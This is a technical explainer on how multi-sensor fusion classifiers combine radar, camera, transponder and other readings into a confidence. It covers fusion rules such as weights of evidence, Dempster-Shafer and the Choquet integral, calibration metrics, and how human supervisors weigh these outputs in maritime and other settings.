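# Explaining a multi-sensor classifier's confidence, and how human supervisors use the explanation

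## What a multi-sensor classifier tells its supervisor

A multi-sensor classifier is a computer system that takes readings of one object from several instruments and returns a single answer about what the object is, usually with a probability. Navies study such systems for telling warships from fishing boats, car makers for finding pedestrians, and railways for spotting obstacles on level crossings. Engineers call merging the readings sensor fusion, and they call each kind of data, such as radar returns or infrared images, a modality. A system that merges the data to produce a class label with a probability is a fused classifier. Often a person, here called the supervisor, sees the output and decides whether to act on it.

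### Why combine sensors, and where

No single instrument identifies a ship well. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a paper on disguised uncrewed boats, describes the limits of each. Radar measures range and bearing over time, which gives a track but no vessel type. A camera with a trained detector gives a type, but it relies on the vessel's appearance, which an attacker can change. The automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts name, type and position, would identify most vessels if everyone carried one and filled it in honestly. But small craft need not carry it, and some crews falsify the name and vessel type, which they enter by hand. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) adds that smugglers and illegal fishers switch their transponders off, and that the exempt vessels are mostly those under 15 to 20 metres. The absence of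 an AIS signal is therefore weak evidence, since the vessel could belong to a smuggler or a weekend sailor.

Sensors used on land have different weaknesses. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate the camera poor in rain and fog and middling at night. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, does well at night, middling in rain and badly in fog. Radar does well in all three, but its resolution is too coarse for detailed classification. Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, report that rain and fog barely affect the inductive loop, a wire coil under a level crossing, which detects cars by their metal but does not detect pedestrians.

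The case for fusion rests on the gaps being different ones. Two identical cameras in the same fog bank add little to each other.

A designer can merge the sensors at three points. Call the raw readings of two sensors $D_1$ and $D_2$. Let $E$ be the step that extracts features (a learned numerical summary of the reading), $H$ the step that turns features into an answer, and $G$ the merging. In a condensed form of the notation that Wei and colleagues use, the designs put the same steps in a different order:

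- Data-level or early fusion, $Z = H(E(G(D_1, D_2)))$, merges the raw readings, for example by projecting radar returns onto the camera image as extra channels.
- Feature-level or intermediate fusion, $Z = H(G(E(D_1), E(D_2)))$, summarises each sensor separately and merges the summaries.
- Decision-level or late fusion, $Z = G(H(E(D_1)), H(E(D_2)))$, lets each sensor's data produce its own verdict and merges the verdicts.

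Early fusion gives the network access to fine correspondences between the raw signals, but Yan and Bengtsson warn that one degraded sensor can then drag down the whole network. Feature-level fusion is the most widely used according to Wei and colleagues, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds the same preference among recent camera-radar models. Late fusion is modular and easy to extend, at the price of detail that shows only when the signals meet earlier. (The names are looser than the formulas. The camera-radar study files under late fusion a network that joins features after separate encoders, which by the definitions above is feature-level.)

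A late-fusion system computes separate scores for the radar and the camera, so a display can show both to the supervisor. The other two designs need not compute a separate camera score, so anyone who wants to know what the camera contributed has to reconstruct it.

### Label, confidence, reliability, explanation

Displays tend not to distinguish between four things, and a small real system helps to show the differences. In *Integrating Learning and Reasoning Services for Explainable Information Fusion*, Harborne, Willis and colleagues built two services that assess London traffic from public road cameras. One is a neural network that processes still images. The other combines motion in short video clips, the output of a car detector and the road's speed limit from a map.

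The label is the classifier's answer, "congested" or "not congested". The confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to that answer in one case, say 0.9 for this image of this junction. The reliability is how often the classifier is right over many cases. In the published counts, the image network was right on 3,885 of 3,986 test cases (97 per cent) and the video service on 591 of 733 clips (81 per cent). The explanation is any information the system gives about why it produced its answer. For the image network, this can be a saliency map, which colours the image regions that pushed the rating up or down. For the video service, it can be the rule that fired and the speeds that triggered it.

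A reliability figure describes the cases it was measured on. Harborne and colleagues took their labelled images from five locations over 24 hours and split them at random into training and test sets, so the 97 per cent applies to those cameras on that day. Reliability may well be lower on a new road in snow.

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets about 90 per cent of cases right when its confidence is 0.9. Whether a real classifier is calibrated has to be measured. Even a calibrated classifier's confidence may not help a supervisor find its errors. A classifier that gave every traffic image a confidence of 0.97 would be calibrated on a set where it was right 97 per cent of the time, but its errors would have the same confidence as its correct answers. The real network's confidence was more useful, since most of the images it got wrong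 had probabilities close to 50 per cent.

An explanation can undercut a high confidence. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, imagine an analyst who sees that a vehicle classifier has relied on a camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so discounts the label. Then the enemy brings out a new pattern. The image now resembles nothing in the training data, any explanation may be meaningless, and what the analyst needs is a warning that the input is unfamiliar. Tomsett and colleagues admit that the scenario is contrived, but it does show that neither kind of information can stand in for the other. (By "trust calibration" they mean something about the person, namely whether trust matches what the system deserves.)

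### The supervisor's four outcomes

The people who receive these outputs are often less specialised than their predecessors. *Sensing what matters* (Van Norden, 2010), a thesis centred on the Royal Netherlands Navy, describes ships on which each sensor used to have its own trained operator. One generalist now has to run them all and can no longer ask a radar specialist whether the radar picture looks right.

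Suppose the classifier offers one of two labels and the supervisor either accepts or rejects it. The supervisor can err by accepting a wrong label, which is called misuse, or by rejecting a right one, which is called disuse. The terms come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, which used them more broadly for overreliance on automation and neglect of it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused automatic controllers that would have helped them.

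Disuse is often reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare the target is. If one contact in a thousand is hostile, a detector that wrongly flags only 2 per cent of harmless contacts still raises about twenty false alarms for each hostile vessel, so the crew has good reason to distrust the alarm.

A supervisor can always reduce misuse by increasing disuse, or the reverse, so counting the two separately is not enough. The table gives invented counts for three supervisors. Each receives the same 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, which is roughly the accuracy of the London video service.

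| Supervisor | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected (disuse) | Wrong advice accepted (misuse) | Wrong advice rejected | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 74 |
| C | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 92 |

B rejects more advice than A, both right and wrong, so B shows less misuse and looks more careful. B is hardly any better than A at telling right advice from wrong, but C can tell them apart.

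Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tables, measures each property separately. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that the supervisor accepts and $F$ the share of wrong advice that the supervisor accepts, and let $z$ convert a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, how well the supervisor tells right advice from wrong, is $d' = z(H) - z(F)$. Response bias, how strongly the supervisor leans toward accepting or rejecting advice, is $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z(H) + z(F))$, and a negative value means leaning toward accepting. A and B have almost the same sensitivity, about 0.8, but A's bias is −1.2 and B's is −0.4. C has the same bias as B and a sensitivity of 2.5.

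So a display that only makes people warier can turn an A into a B. That may be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice means firing on a fishing boat, but it doesn't teach anyone which advice to doubt. The same arithmetic applies to the classifier. Based on their published counts, the London image network has a sensitivity of about 3.9 and the video service about 1.8, though they were tested on different sets.

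### A design for a submarine, and the work on tracing sensors

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a fairly complete design for showing all this to a person. A submarine raises its optronic mast, a modern periscope, and scans the full circle. Software draws a box around each vessel and shows its distance, label and confidence. It finds three vessels, the same number as an earlier sonar scan. Two get a civilian label. The third gets a red box and a "class confidence warning", along with the confidence for each of the two candidate labels and a reminder of the harm each mistake would do, either to the submarine or to civilians.

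The officer clicks to acknowledge the warning, and the software logs the acknowledgement. Two heat maps then show which parts of the vessel supported "military" and which supported "fishing". The display also shows, beside the maps, what the software predicts will happen under each label. If the vessel is a fishing boat, a collision rule applies. If it is military, the software predicts an attack from the same course and range. The officer sees that the bow drove the military score, zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, and orders the submarine to dive out of the boat's way.

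HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB support the story with output for one real photograph of a whaling ship, which they chose for the purpose. The top class was "training ship" at 28 per cent, which they count as rather civilian, followed by "patrol boat" at 20 per cent. An officer cannot tell from these two scores how likely the ship is to be civilian. If the scores of all the classes add up to one, the other 52 per cent belongs to vessel types that the example leaves out, so the total for "civilian" could be anything from 28 to 80 per cent. The confidence also comes from the periscope image alone, and the sonar only confirms the number of vessels, so the classifier barely fuses the two sensors, if at all. The interface is a schematic, and the white paper reports no trial with officers.

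What it gets right, I would argue on the design's behalf, is treating low confidence as a reason to do something.

The white paper's second design, for guarding a military camp, goes further. An airborne camera picks up a group of people on one side of the camp and a fast-moving vehicle on another. The classifier has high confidence that the group consists of people but low confidence about whether they are running, playing or digging, and the display shows the officer that more information is needed. The officer then activates two ground cameras, which turn automatically towards the two events. Van Norden had proposed much the same approach for ships, with the system requesting new sensor readings when classifiers give conflicting results, starting with the object that could turn out to be the most dangerous.

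Neither design shows which sensor drove a fused answer. Researchers at Cardiff University and IBM worked on that problem with British and American defence laboratories. *Multimodal explanations for AI-based multisensor fusion* (Braines, Preece and Harborne, 2018) discusses it and was presented at a NATO meeting on military sensor fusion. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) illustrates why it matters with an invented case. Video from a marketplace triggers an alert for violent activity. Audio from the same minutes contains rhythmic chanting, and someone who knows the region recognises a harmless dance. A supervisor who saw only the video alert would have no reason to doubt it.

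They propose a layered explanation. Traceability ties the output to the model's internal states, justification relates it to things a person can recognise, and assurance links it to policy and to the alternatives the system considered. In *VADR*, Taylor, Hiley and colleagues (2020) then built part of the traceability layer for networks that merge video and audio at the feature level. Their method draws a separate saliency map for each modality and shows which modality contributed most to the decision. NATO's more recent work focused on performance. CS Sopra Steria's *NATO SET 322 RTG concludes three years of collaborative research* reports that a group from 12 member countries finished its work on evaluating tracking and fusion algorithms in March 2026.

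This design work leaves two questions open. The first is whether anyone can trace the number on the screen to the readings that caused it, so that "mostly the camera" is a true statement about the system. The second is whether supervisors who see that statement decide better than supervisors who see only the number. A yes to either question does not settle the other. For example, a perfectly faithful heat map could still lead an officer who had never seen a whaling harpoon to mistake it for a gun.

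## How separate readings become one probability

The surest way to trace a probability is to redo the calculation that produced it. Several late-fusion rules allow this because they combine the sensors' separate outputs with a short formula. The rules differ in what they show an inspector, meaning anyone who checks the calculation, whether a supervisor, an engineer or an accident investigator. Most of them also depend on an assumption that the calculation doesn't show.

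### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a boat is nearing a port where one in ten such boats is a threat. Before any sensor reading, the odds of a threat are 1 to 9. The radar then picks up a fast, straight approach. Threats produce that reading six times as often as harmless boats do, so its likelihood ratio is 6. The camera's detector returns "attack craft", which has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the transponder is silent, which has a likelihood ratio of 3.

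Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds. With $T$ for threat, $N$ for harmless and $E$ for a reading,

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

So the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose the three readings are independent within each class, so once we know whether a boat is a threat, the radar reading doesn't help predict the camera reading. Then the likelihood ratios multiply. The odds become 1/9 × 6 × 4 × 3, which is 8 to 1, and the probability of a threat is 8/9, or 0.889.

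Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds after the reading equal the log-odds before it plus the logarithm of the ratio. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, calls this logarithm the weight of evidence. In *Weight of Evidence*, he compares it to weights on the scales of justice, with evidence for a hypothesis in one pan and evidence against it in the other. Turing measured it in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Good says one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, is roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

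| Evidence | Odds or likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of a threat | 1 to 9 | −9.54 |
| Radar: fast, straight approach | 6 | +7.78 |
| Camera: "attack craft" | 4 | +6.02 |
| Transponder: silent | 3 | +4.77 |
| Total | 8 to 1 | +9.03 |

An inspector can check each line against records and see where the readings disagree, which the probability alone doesn't show. If the transponder had broadcast a fishing registration with a ratio of 1/3, its line would show −4.77 and the probability would be 0.47. A supervisor who saw only 0.47 couldn't tell whether the boat had two strong readings for a threat and one against, as in this case, or only one reading, with a ratio of 8 in favor of a threat.

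Lists of this kind appeared in medicine forty years ago. GLADYS, a system for diagnosing dyspepsia that Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones published in 1984, explained a diagnosis with a table of the findings that contributed to it and those that conflicted with it (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993, *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*).

Each line on the list describes one reading, which can be far from the sensor's average. Good calculates how far by assuming that the weights follow a normal curve. If a sensor gives 16 decibans in favour of the truth on average, a ratio of 40, then the ratio will be above 600 about one time in six and below 2.5 about as often. Once in 740 cases, the evidence will favour the wrong answer by more than 100 to 1. Good finds this spread disturbing for radar. Because readings vary this much, a weak line for one boat is no sign of a faulty sensor.

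### When two sensors respond to the same cue

Suppose that the radar responds to speed and the camera's detector has learned to respond to the bow wave that speed creates. Each likelihood ratio is still correct on its own, but the two readings overlap, so their combined ratio is 8 instead of 24. The odds become 1/9 × 8 × 3, or 2.67 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.727. Some invented counts show how this can happen.

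| Response | Per 1,000 threats | Per 1,000 harmless boats | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| Camera | 800 | 200 | 4 |
| Both, if independent | 480 | 20 | 24 |
| Both, if they share a cue | 560 | 70 | 8 |

Testing the radar and the camera separately gives the first two rows whichever of the last two is true. The evidence list therefore has the same three lines and weights in both cases and looks equally convincing. But among boats with these readings, one in nine is harmless in the first case and three in eleven in the second.

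Good notes a condition that helps to explain the failure. Weights can simply be added only if the readings are independent under both hypotheses, and this usually requires each hypothesis to be "simple", meaning that it completely fixes the probabilities of the readings. "Harmless" is not simple, since it covers trawlers, yachts and speedboats. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmless boats are speedboats, and the radar responds to 70 of them and the camera to 95. Among the other 900, the radar responds to 30 and the camera to 105. If the sensors are independent within each group, both will respond to an average of 66.5 speedboats and 3.5 other boats. The total is 70, the same as the shared-cue figure. The dependence can therefore come entirely from grouping different boats together, and a designer can remove this kind of dependence by giving speedboats their own class.

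The designer can also change the list so that each line shows what a sensor adds to the lines above it. If the radar comes first, its ratio is 6 and the camera adds a factor of only 8/6, about 1.2 decibans. If the camera comes first, its ratio is 4 and the radar adds a factor of 2. The total is the same in either order, but the camera's contribution changes. Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, point out this dependence on order in an "evidence balance sheet" that Madigan and colleagues built from Good's weights. (Averaging over all the orders gives the Shapley value, covered later.) A single line reading "radar and camera together, 8" avoids the problem but doesn't separate the two sensors.

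One way to test whether the cue is shared is to use a theorem of Turing's that Good reports. Among harmless boats, the likelihood ratio in favour of "threat" must average exactly 1, if the average includes the boats on which a sensor did not respond. Good recommends the theorem as a check on calculations, and it can also be used to check the product of the sensors' ratios. In the invented counts, the product of the radar and camera ratios averages 1 over harmless boats when the sensors are independent and 2.04 when they share the cue. To run this test, the port needs only a log of harmless boats, which make up most of its traffic. The test would miss dependence that exists only among threats.

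Another remedy is to fit the weights jointly. Seymour, Green and Vaz (1990), in *Making better decisions*, used the Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones scoring method to predict breathing complications in elderly patients after surgery. The method combines Bayes' theorem with logistic regression, which fits all the weights together to cases with known outcomes. Two signs that tend to occur together then get smaller weights than they would if each were fitted separately. A person can still add up the weights, but fitting them requires past cases that record all the signs at once, and a port that has met few real threats has few such cases.

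Roheda, Krim and Riggan (2019), in *Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion*, treat dependence as a dial. At one extreme, similar sensors such as five radars watching one object only confirm each other. At the other, dissimilar sensors each contribute something new. Their rule calculates the joint probability of the readings under the strongest possible dependence and under none, then mixes the two:

$$P = \rho \, P_{\text{dependent}} + (1-\rho) \, P_{\text{independent}}$$

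In the port example, with $\rho$ applied within each class, the pair is worth 24 when $\rho = 0$ and 6, the same as the radar alone, when $\rho = 1$. A value of about 0.6 gives roughly 8. An inspector can at least see $\rho$ and dispute it, whereas the plain product sets it to zero without displaying it.

In the same paper, Roheda and colleagues detect damaged sensors and replace their features with ones reconstructed from what the sensors have in common. This protects accuracy, but it could mislead anyone reading a sensor-by-sensor list. If the list gave a broken radar its own line, computed from features reconstructed partly from camera data, it would count camera evidence a second time as radar evidence.

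### Ratios from a table of past errors

Likelihood ratios have to come from somewhere, and an obvious source is a confusion matrix, the table that counts how often a classifier gave each answer for each true class. Blum, Gawel and colleagues (2018), in *Modular Sensor Fusion for Semantic Segmentation*, built a fusion rule on it. They trained one network on colour images of streets and another on depth images, each to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. If $M_i[j][k]$ is the number of times network $i$ answered $j$ when the truth was $k$, then the probability of that answer given that truth is

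$$p(\text{answer } j \mid k) = \frac{M_i[j][k]}{\sum_{m} M_i[m][k]}$$

For each class $k$, the method adds $\log p(k)$ to the logarithms of these probabilities for all the networks. The fused label is the class with the largest sum. This extends the evidence list to many classes. An inspector can look up every entry and count the cases it is based on.

Blum and colleagues justify the addition by saying that the true class accounts for any dependence between the sensors. That is doubtful for much the same reason as at the port. A distant pedestrian is small in both images, so both networks are more likely to miss that pedestrian.

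The rule also discards information, because it uses only each network's chosen label. If the colour network chooses road, that choice counts the same whether road scored barely higher than pavement or was nearly certain. A second version uses the whole set of scores. For each true class, it fits a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over sets of scores that add up to one) and calculates how typical the current scores are of that class. This version has no more parameters than the matrix has entries, but none of them is a frequency that anyone can count.

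The experiments measured the overlap between predicted and true areas as a percentage of their union, averaged over the classes. Lane markings in simulated scenes gave the clearest result, since a depth sensor cannot detect paint. The colour network scored 66.7 for this class. Averaging its scores with the depth network's reduced this to 54.4, while the confusion-matrix rule reached 67.2 and the Dirichlet rule 68.3. In another test, Blum and colleagues used a depth network trained only on simulation, which was almost useless on real streets. The colour network scored 69.2 over all classes. Averaging reduced this to 62.7, while the confusion-matrix rule kept it at 69.2.

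So the rule is good at ignoring a bad sensor but was less good at benefiting from a decent one. With a depth network trained on the real images, the confusion-matrix rule scored 68.8 and the Dirichlet rule 69.2, no better than colour alone. The Dirichlet rule also did worse than either sensor alone with a different network design, whose scores were often spread over several classes. It scored 67.0, compared with about 72 for each sensor.

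### Leaving weight on "unknown"

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is balanced or that there is hardly any evidence. The theory of belief functions, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, distinguishes the two cases by letting a source assign part of its weight to "unknown".

Consider a second boat. The camera's report puts 0.7 on "threat" and leaves 0.3 on "unknown", which means that 0.3 of the weight commits to nothing. This boat's transponder is on and broadcasts a fishing registration. Crews can falsify that, so the transponder's report puts 0.6 on "harmless" and 0.4 on "unknown". Dempster's rule multiplies every part of one report by every part of the other:

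| | Transponder: harmless (0.6) | Transponder: unknown (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera: threat (0.7)** | conflict 0.42 | threat 0.28 |
| **Camera: unknown (0.3)** | harmless 0.18 | unknown 0.12 |

A boat can't be both a threat and harmless, so Dempster's rule drops the 0.42 assigned to that combination and divides the remaining values by 0.58 so that they add up to one. The results are 0.483 for threat, 0.310 for harmless and 0.207 for unknown.

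An inspector learns more from these three figures than from one probability. The support for a threat is at least 0.483, and it could rise to 0.690 if everything now unknown turned out to point that way. But the division has removed the most useful fact about this boat, that its two sources contradict each other. A single sensor that reported 0.483, 0.310 and 0.207 would produce the same display with no conflict. If the designer moves the conflict to "unknown" instead of dropping it, the figures are 0.28, 0.18 and 0.54, and the supervisor sees a boat about which rather little is known.

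With more conflict the result can be absurd, as Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, argued. In a maritime version of his example, the camera puts 0.99 on "warship" and 0.01 on "tug", and the radar puts 0.99 on "trawler" and 0.01 on "tug". Only "tug" has support from both sensors, so normalisation gives it a weight of 1, although both rated it very unlikely. Displaying the conflict of 0.9999 beside the answer would warn users not to believe it.

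Discounting addresses the cause of the conflict. Before combining the reports, the designer scales down a doubtful source's figures and moves the remainder to "unknown". If port officials trust transponder registrations only half the time, the 0.6 on harmless becomes 0.3 and the unknown part becomes 0.7. The conflict halves to 0.21, and the combined figures are 0.620 for threat, 0.114 for harmless and 0.266 for unknown. The inspector can read the discount and dispute it, but someone has to choose it. Zoghlami, Kaden and colleagues (2021), in *AI-Based Multi Sensor Fusion for Smart Decision Making*, mention a method by Song and colleagues that rates conflicting sensors automatically while the system runs, but object that it is complex and requires a strong mathematical background. An inspector without that background would again have to take the number on trust.

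Discounting does not correct for a cue that sources share, and Dempster's rule, like multiplying likelihood ratios, assumes that the sources are independent. If a designer enters two nearly identical frames from the same camera as two sources, each with 0.7 on threat, the combined weight on threat rises to 0.91, even though the second frame added no information.

The 0.483 is also easy to misread as the probability of a threat. It isn't one, because the calculation never used the fact that only one boat in ten is a threat. Adding that fact as a third source, with 0.1 on threat and 0.9 on harmless, lowers the figure to 0.129.

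Some statisticians have had reservations about the theory. Good said he had "not yet understood" Shafer's version of it. Lacave and Díez thought it lacked an agreed interpretation and was impractical for real problems until graphical methods arrived. The lack of an agreed interpretation is probably the more serious problem for a supervisor, because nobody can check a weight of 0.483 against a record of outcomes without first agreeing on what it predicts.

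### Weights for groups of sensors

The Choquet integral deals with overlap directly, by giving a weight to every group of sensors as well as to each one. Write $g(A)$ for the weight of group $A$. The empty group has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding a sensor to a group never lowers its weight. To fuse the scores, sort them from highest to lowest as $h_1 \geq h_2 \geq \dots \geq h_n$, and let $A_i$ be the group of sensors with the top $i$ scores. Then

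$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \,\bigl[\, g(A_i) - g(A_{i-1}) \,\bigr]$$

Each score thus counts by as much as its sensor adds to the group already in the sum.

In the port example, suppose the threat scores are 0.9 from the radar, 0.8 from the camera and 0.3 from the transponder (all invented), and the sensors' individual weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Because the radar and camera overlap, the pair gets a weight of 0.6 rather than the 0.9 their separate weights add up to. The radar then contributes 0.9 × 0.5, the camera 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) and the transponder 0.3 × (1 − 0.6), for a total of 0.65. The camera's high score adds only 0.08 because the radar has already covered most of what the camera could add. Unlike the evidence list, this rule explicitly records the shared cue, in the pair's weight.

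The number of weights grows quickly with the number of sensors. Three sensors need six weights, apart from the two that the definition fixes, and ten sensors need 1,022. A table of 1,022 numbers is too long to read easily, so analysts summarise it with indices. One is the Shapley value, which here is the average weight a sensor adds to a group over all the orders in which sensors can be added. Another is the interaction index, which measures how much more or less each pair of sensors contributes together than separately, averaged over the other sensors present. Suppose the transponder doesn't overlap with either of the other sensors, so that it weighs 0.8 together with the radar and 0.7 together with the camera. The interaction index is then −0.25 for radar and camera, which marks them as redundant, and +0.05 for each of the other pairs.

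Murray, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable AI for Understanding Decisions and Data-Driven Optimization of the Choquet Integral*, reviewed the existing indices and introduced new ones that draw on the data. They tested their work on a set of image networks for remote sensing, and were motivated partly by the concern that users of a learned fusion rule have little idea how far to trust it on new cases. The formula justifies that concern, because the calculation for each boat uses only the weights for that boat's ordering of the sensors. If the transponder never had the highest score in training, the data did not determine the weight it gets when it comes first, and a default was used instead. The Shapley value and the interaction index average over such default weights as well as the learned ones, so both can depend partly on values that no training case determined.

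The result is also a score rather than a probability, because the formula does not guarantee that 65 per cent of the boats that score 0.65 are threats.

### Learned sensor weights and the option to decline

Zoghlami and colleagues, who worked at the chip maker Infineon and a university in Mittweida, Germany, wanted to find out which sensors were worth combining without collecting much data. Their classifier compares each new case with prototypes, which are learned typical examples of each class. A neural network first turns each sensor's reading into features. For each prototype, the system measures a distance $d_i$ for every sensor $i$ and adds the distances up with learned weights:

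$$D = \sum_{i} \alpha_i \, d_i$$

The classifier assigns the label of the prototype with the smallest total distance. An inspector can see which prototype that was and how much each sensor contributed to its distance.

The system can also decline to answer. It compares the distance to the nearest prototype, $d^{*}$, with the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, $d^{**}$:

$$r = \frac{d^{**} - d^{*}}{d^{**} + d^{*}}$$

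If $r$ is below a chosen threshold, the system rejects the case. Zoghlami and colleagues say a case may be doubtful because it lies between classes or because it is unlike anything in training. $r$ detects the first kind better than the second. For example, if two prototypes lie on a line at 0 and 10 and distances are squared, as in their method, a case at 4, fairly close to its prototype, gets an $r$ of 0.38. A case at −10 is as far from its nearest prototype as the two prototypes are from each other, yet it gets 0.6 and so looks safer.

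Their main test was to distinguish images with a person from images without one, using a radar and a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance by timing reflected light. They counted the camera as two sensors because it supplies both a brightness image, called amplitude, and a depth image. Each of the three sensors had just 100 images with a person and 60 without. The fused classifier was right on 90.2 per cent of a small test set, and the learned weights were 46 per cent for amplitude, 30 for depth and 22 for radar. A second system, which combined a microphone and a pressure sensor to recognise four events such as breaking glass, was right only 50 per cent of the time. It still produced weights, with sound about 7 per cent ahead of pressure, so readable weights evidently don't guarantee that the classifier works.

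The weights need careful interpretation. Each weight multiplies a distance, so a sensor with typically large distances can dominate the sum even if its weight is small. The figure "46 per cent amplitude" describes training as a whole, not the case in front of the supervisor.

Zoghlami and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each sensor and used 160 new images to test different thresholds for declining to classify an image. By the time a classifier had declined 20 images it would have got right, it had caught only about four to six of its errors. When they added four kinds of artificial noise to the images, only the radar classifier was stable under all of them, while the amplitude classifier was unstable under three. A supervisor who used the learned weights to decide which sensor to trust in bad conditions would have trusted amplitude most and radar least.

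## Whether the stated confidence matches the error rate

A fusion rule can be easy to inspect and still give the wrong probability. Suppose the port logs the weather and every alert that its fused classifier issues at 90 per cent confidence. After a season, patrol boats have found 180 of the 200 alerts to be right. That matches the stated confidence, so the system looks calibrated overall, but its accuracy may still vary with the weather.

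| Conditions | Alerts | Right | Share right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 160 | 152 | 95% | 90% |
| Fog | 40 | 28 | 70% | 90% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% | 90% |

In fog, an alert is three times as likely to be wrong as the display implies. The overall error rate matches the stated confidence only because four alerts in five came in clear weather, when the classifier is wrong less often than the display implies. If half of the alerts had come in fog, the classifier would have been right 82.5 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence would still have been 90 per cent.

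A supervisor on watch in fog needs to know the 70 per cent figure. It is based on only forty alerts, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 55 and 82 per cent, but that whole range is below 90 per cent.

### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram shows the same comparison at every level of confidence. An engineer sorts test cases into bins by stated confidence (50 to 60 per cent, 60 to 70 and so on) and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

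Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of cases, acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf is the average stated confidence in that bin. If a classifier is right on 80 of the 100 cases where it states a confidence of 0.9, and on 180 of the 300 cases where it states 0.6, its ECE is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0, or 2.5 percentage points.

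The port's 200 alerts all fall into one bin, where accuracy equals average confidence, so their ECE is zero. The ECE is 5 points for the clear-weather alerts alone and 20 for the fog alerts alone.

The Brier score does register the difference. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

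A lower Brier score is better. Stating 0.9 confidence for every alert scores 0.090, while stating 0.95 in clear weather and 0.70 in fog scores 0.080, although both policies have an ECE of zero. However, the Brier score mixes calibration with how easy the cases are, so a good score on easy cases can hide poor calibration.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a classifier will perform better when it can decline the cases it is least certain about. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* with MedFuse, a network that merges hospital records with chest X-rays to flag 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. MedFuse had a low ECE of about 2 points. Declining the patients it was least certain about should have left it with easier ones, but its AUROC (the chance that a random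 patient with a condition scores higher than a random patient without it) fell from 0.739 to 0.705. A version whose training gave extra weight to rare conditions had a higher ECE of 4.9 points, yet its AUROC rose from 0.742 to 0.764 when it could decline patients.

Lechuga López and colleagues blame miscalibration within classes, but they measure it by grouping patients by true diagnosis, which can make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 patients a 10 per cent chance of a condition that ten of them have. The classifier is calibrated for the whole group, but its estimate looks 90 points too low among the ten who are ill. Grouping by weather avoids this because the supervisor knows the weather before knowing the answer.

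### Temperature scaling

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues described in 2017. A neural network gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

1. Train the network and freeze it.
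2. Run it on labelled cases that it did not train on.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the true labels of those cases the highest probability overall (formally, the lowest average of $-\log p$ for the true class).
4. Use that $T$ for every new case.

Suppose the logits for one vessel are 4 for "warship", 1 for "trawler" and 0 for "tug". With $T = 1$ the confidence in "warship" is 0.94, and with $T = 2$ it is 0.74. The label stays the same, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. But if the display raises an alert when confidence reaches 0.9, this vessel triggers it before scaling and not after.

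On MedFuse, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 2.08 to 1.97 points without changing either AUROC. When there are only two possible answers, scaling keeps the cases in the same order from least to most certain, so it can't help anyone choose which ones to doubt.

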